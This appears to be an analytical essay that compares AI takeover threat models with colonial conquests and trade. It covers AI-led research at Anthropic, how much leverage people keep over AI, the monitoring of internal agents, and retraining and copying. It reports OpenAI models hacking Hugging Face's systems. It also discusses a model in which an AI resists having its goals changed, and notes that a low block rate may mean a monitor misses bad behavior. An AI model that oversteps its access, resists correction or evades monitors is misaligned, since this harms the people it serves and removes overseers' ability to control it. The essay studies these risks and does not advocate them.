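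None of these men had spent decades trading peacefully with the people they attacked, so their cases show how a small force can win but reveal little about why a trading partner would turn to force. Cortés's case is relevant to Barnett's argument about legal risk. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him, but Cortés defeated that force and recruited the survivors.

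### What AI still needs from people

AI systems still depend on people to make their chips, run their power stations, and own and maintain their computers. The most detailed evidence that this dependence is shrinking concerns AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research its AI system, Claude, now does.

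Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the nonprofit Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

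Anthropic reported these figures itself, based on internal records such as Slack messages. It was preparing to sell shares on Wall Street, which gave it some reason to make Claude look capable. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI's work is risky.

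An outside check followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

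This is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said publishing that evidence would help other developers go faster.

The share of tasks AI does is also a poor measure of people's leverage. If AI does 99 of a project's 100 tasks, but the project is useless until a person approves the design, people can still stop it. People who do 50 of the tasks would achieve almost nothing by refusing to work if AI could easily take over those tasks tomorrow. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Such a bottleneck gives the reviewers some leverage for now, but it also gives the company a strong reason to automate their job.

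AI's dependence on human skill today most resembles European buyers' dependence on Native people in the fur trade. The buyers needed Native people's skill and labour but could replace some of it, as hatters did when they learned to treat unworn furs with chemicals. Bengal's weavers are a worse match, because the Company still depended on their skill after the conquest, while AI systems learn human skills from what people write and do. If AI developers eventually need no human researchers, Banda would be a closer match, because people other than the Bandanese could learn to tend the nutmeg trees.

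### Land, energy and the speed of change

An AI that wanted as much computing as possible would want electricity, metal and places to put machines, all of which people already use. In this respect it would resemble the settlers more than the traders. The Hudson's Bay Company wanted the forest left to the hunters because they supplied its furs, while farmers wanted the land itself and had no use for the people living there.

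Some people reject the comparison because AI has no hunger for land and does nothing until a person gives it an instruction. The second point describes chatbots better than the systems that companies now train to act on their own. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that AI systems can take things their makers did not mean them to take, but it is not evidence that they want territory. An AI with modest goals might need very little land or power, in which case none of the colonial cases would apply.

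The balance of power could also change faster than it did in most of the colonial cases. Ohio's settler population took twenty years to grow about thirteenfold, while the share of research led by Claude went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. These figures measure different things, since leading research is not the same as being able to win a fight. But a fast change makes the commitment problem worse, because a promise loses its value sooner. British Columbia in 1858 is the nearest match, since the gold miners arrived within months. Officials there could still see how many miners were getting off the boats, whereas much of the evidence of a change in AI's abilities is in company records that outsiders cannot read.

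### Divisions, enforcers and restraint

People are divided today, as they were in Bengal, where some of the nawab's own bankers and generals wanted him gone and found a foreign company useful. Companies and governments compete over AI, and each may want a more capable system than its rivals have. Ghaffary reports that several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, while President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

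It is less clear how divided the AIs would be. Competition between the English and the French raised the prices hunters got for their furs at Fort Albany, so people might get better terms if rival AIs needed their help. But the conquistadors fought one another during their conquests and still won, and Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at coordinating.

In its exposure to outside enforcers, AI is now most like the East India Company in Bengal before 1757. The Company traded under a government that could tax or stop its goods, and it stayed within limits partly because it had once fought that government's overlords and lost. Developers can likewise watch their systems and shut them down. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform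 in August. A monitor screened each action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Mint adds that a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

A low rate of blocking could mean that the AI agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behavior, and the rate alone can't show which. In Bengal, few customs officers dared to stop an Englishman's goods once the East India Company had installed its own nawab. Siam was safer because the neighboring British and French empires each wanted to keep the other out. If AI became stronger than every human government, the only comparable protection would be another AI that preferred people to its AI rival.

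Barnett expects AIs to absorb human norms and legal traditions, which would make robbing people unpopular among them. The colonial record gives little reason to rely on this. Europeans had laws against theft and fraud, and many believed in them, but they found ways to call what they took a purchase, a debt or a grant from an emperor. The directors in London ordered their servants not to acquire territory, but the servants, half a world away, acquired it anyway. An AI's restraint would come from training, so it might be stronger or weaker than this, and none of the three cases is a useful guide to it.

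### Training and copying

AI developers can train a system toward particular goals, test it, and retrain it if they dislike the result, whereas no Mughal emperor could decide what an English clerk would want. If this training works well enough, the AI will not be misaligned, and people will not need leverage to be safe from it. If it works only partly, the attempt may itself cause a conflict, because in Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI has reason to resist having its goals changed.

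Partial success could also lead to an outcome other than trade or conquest. An AI trained on human writing might value things more because people made them, or it might like having people around, as visitors like the animals in a zoo. Either preference could lead it to keep people alive, though not necessarily free.

People's ability to shape AI also depends on who does the training. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's account, people still make the most important contributions to training. If Claude and similar systems take over that work, people will rely on one AI to set the next one's goals.

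The other difference is that AIs can be copied. Clive had about 900 Europeans at Plassey, and each had taken years to grow up and months to reach India by ship. A developer can start another copy of a trained AI as soon as it has a free computer. An AI population could therefore grow as fast as people or machines could build chips and power stations, which is slower than copying a file but much faster than the settlement of Ohio.

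This also weakens Barnett's argument that a capable AI would earn high wages. Suppose an AI does work worth $50 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. Its owner, or the AI itself if it can legally make contracts, profits by running more copies until competition pushes the price of the work down towards $2. The AI then has less to gain from lawful work, and a person doing the same job has to live on about $2 an hour.

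Copies of an AI system might also cooperate better than the East India Company's servants, whose private trade often conflicted with its interests. Thousands of copies with the same goals would have less reason to cheat one another, though that depends on what the goals are. But copying also helps the people who oversee AI. They can test the same system thousands of times before they trust it, and a fault they find in one copy is probably in all the others.
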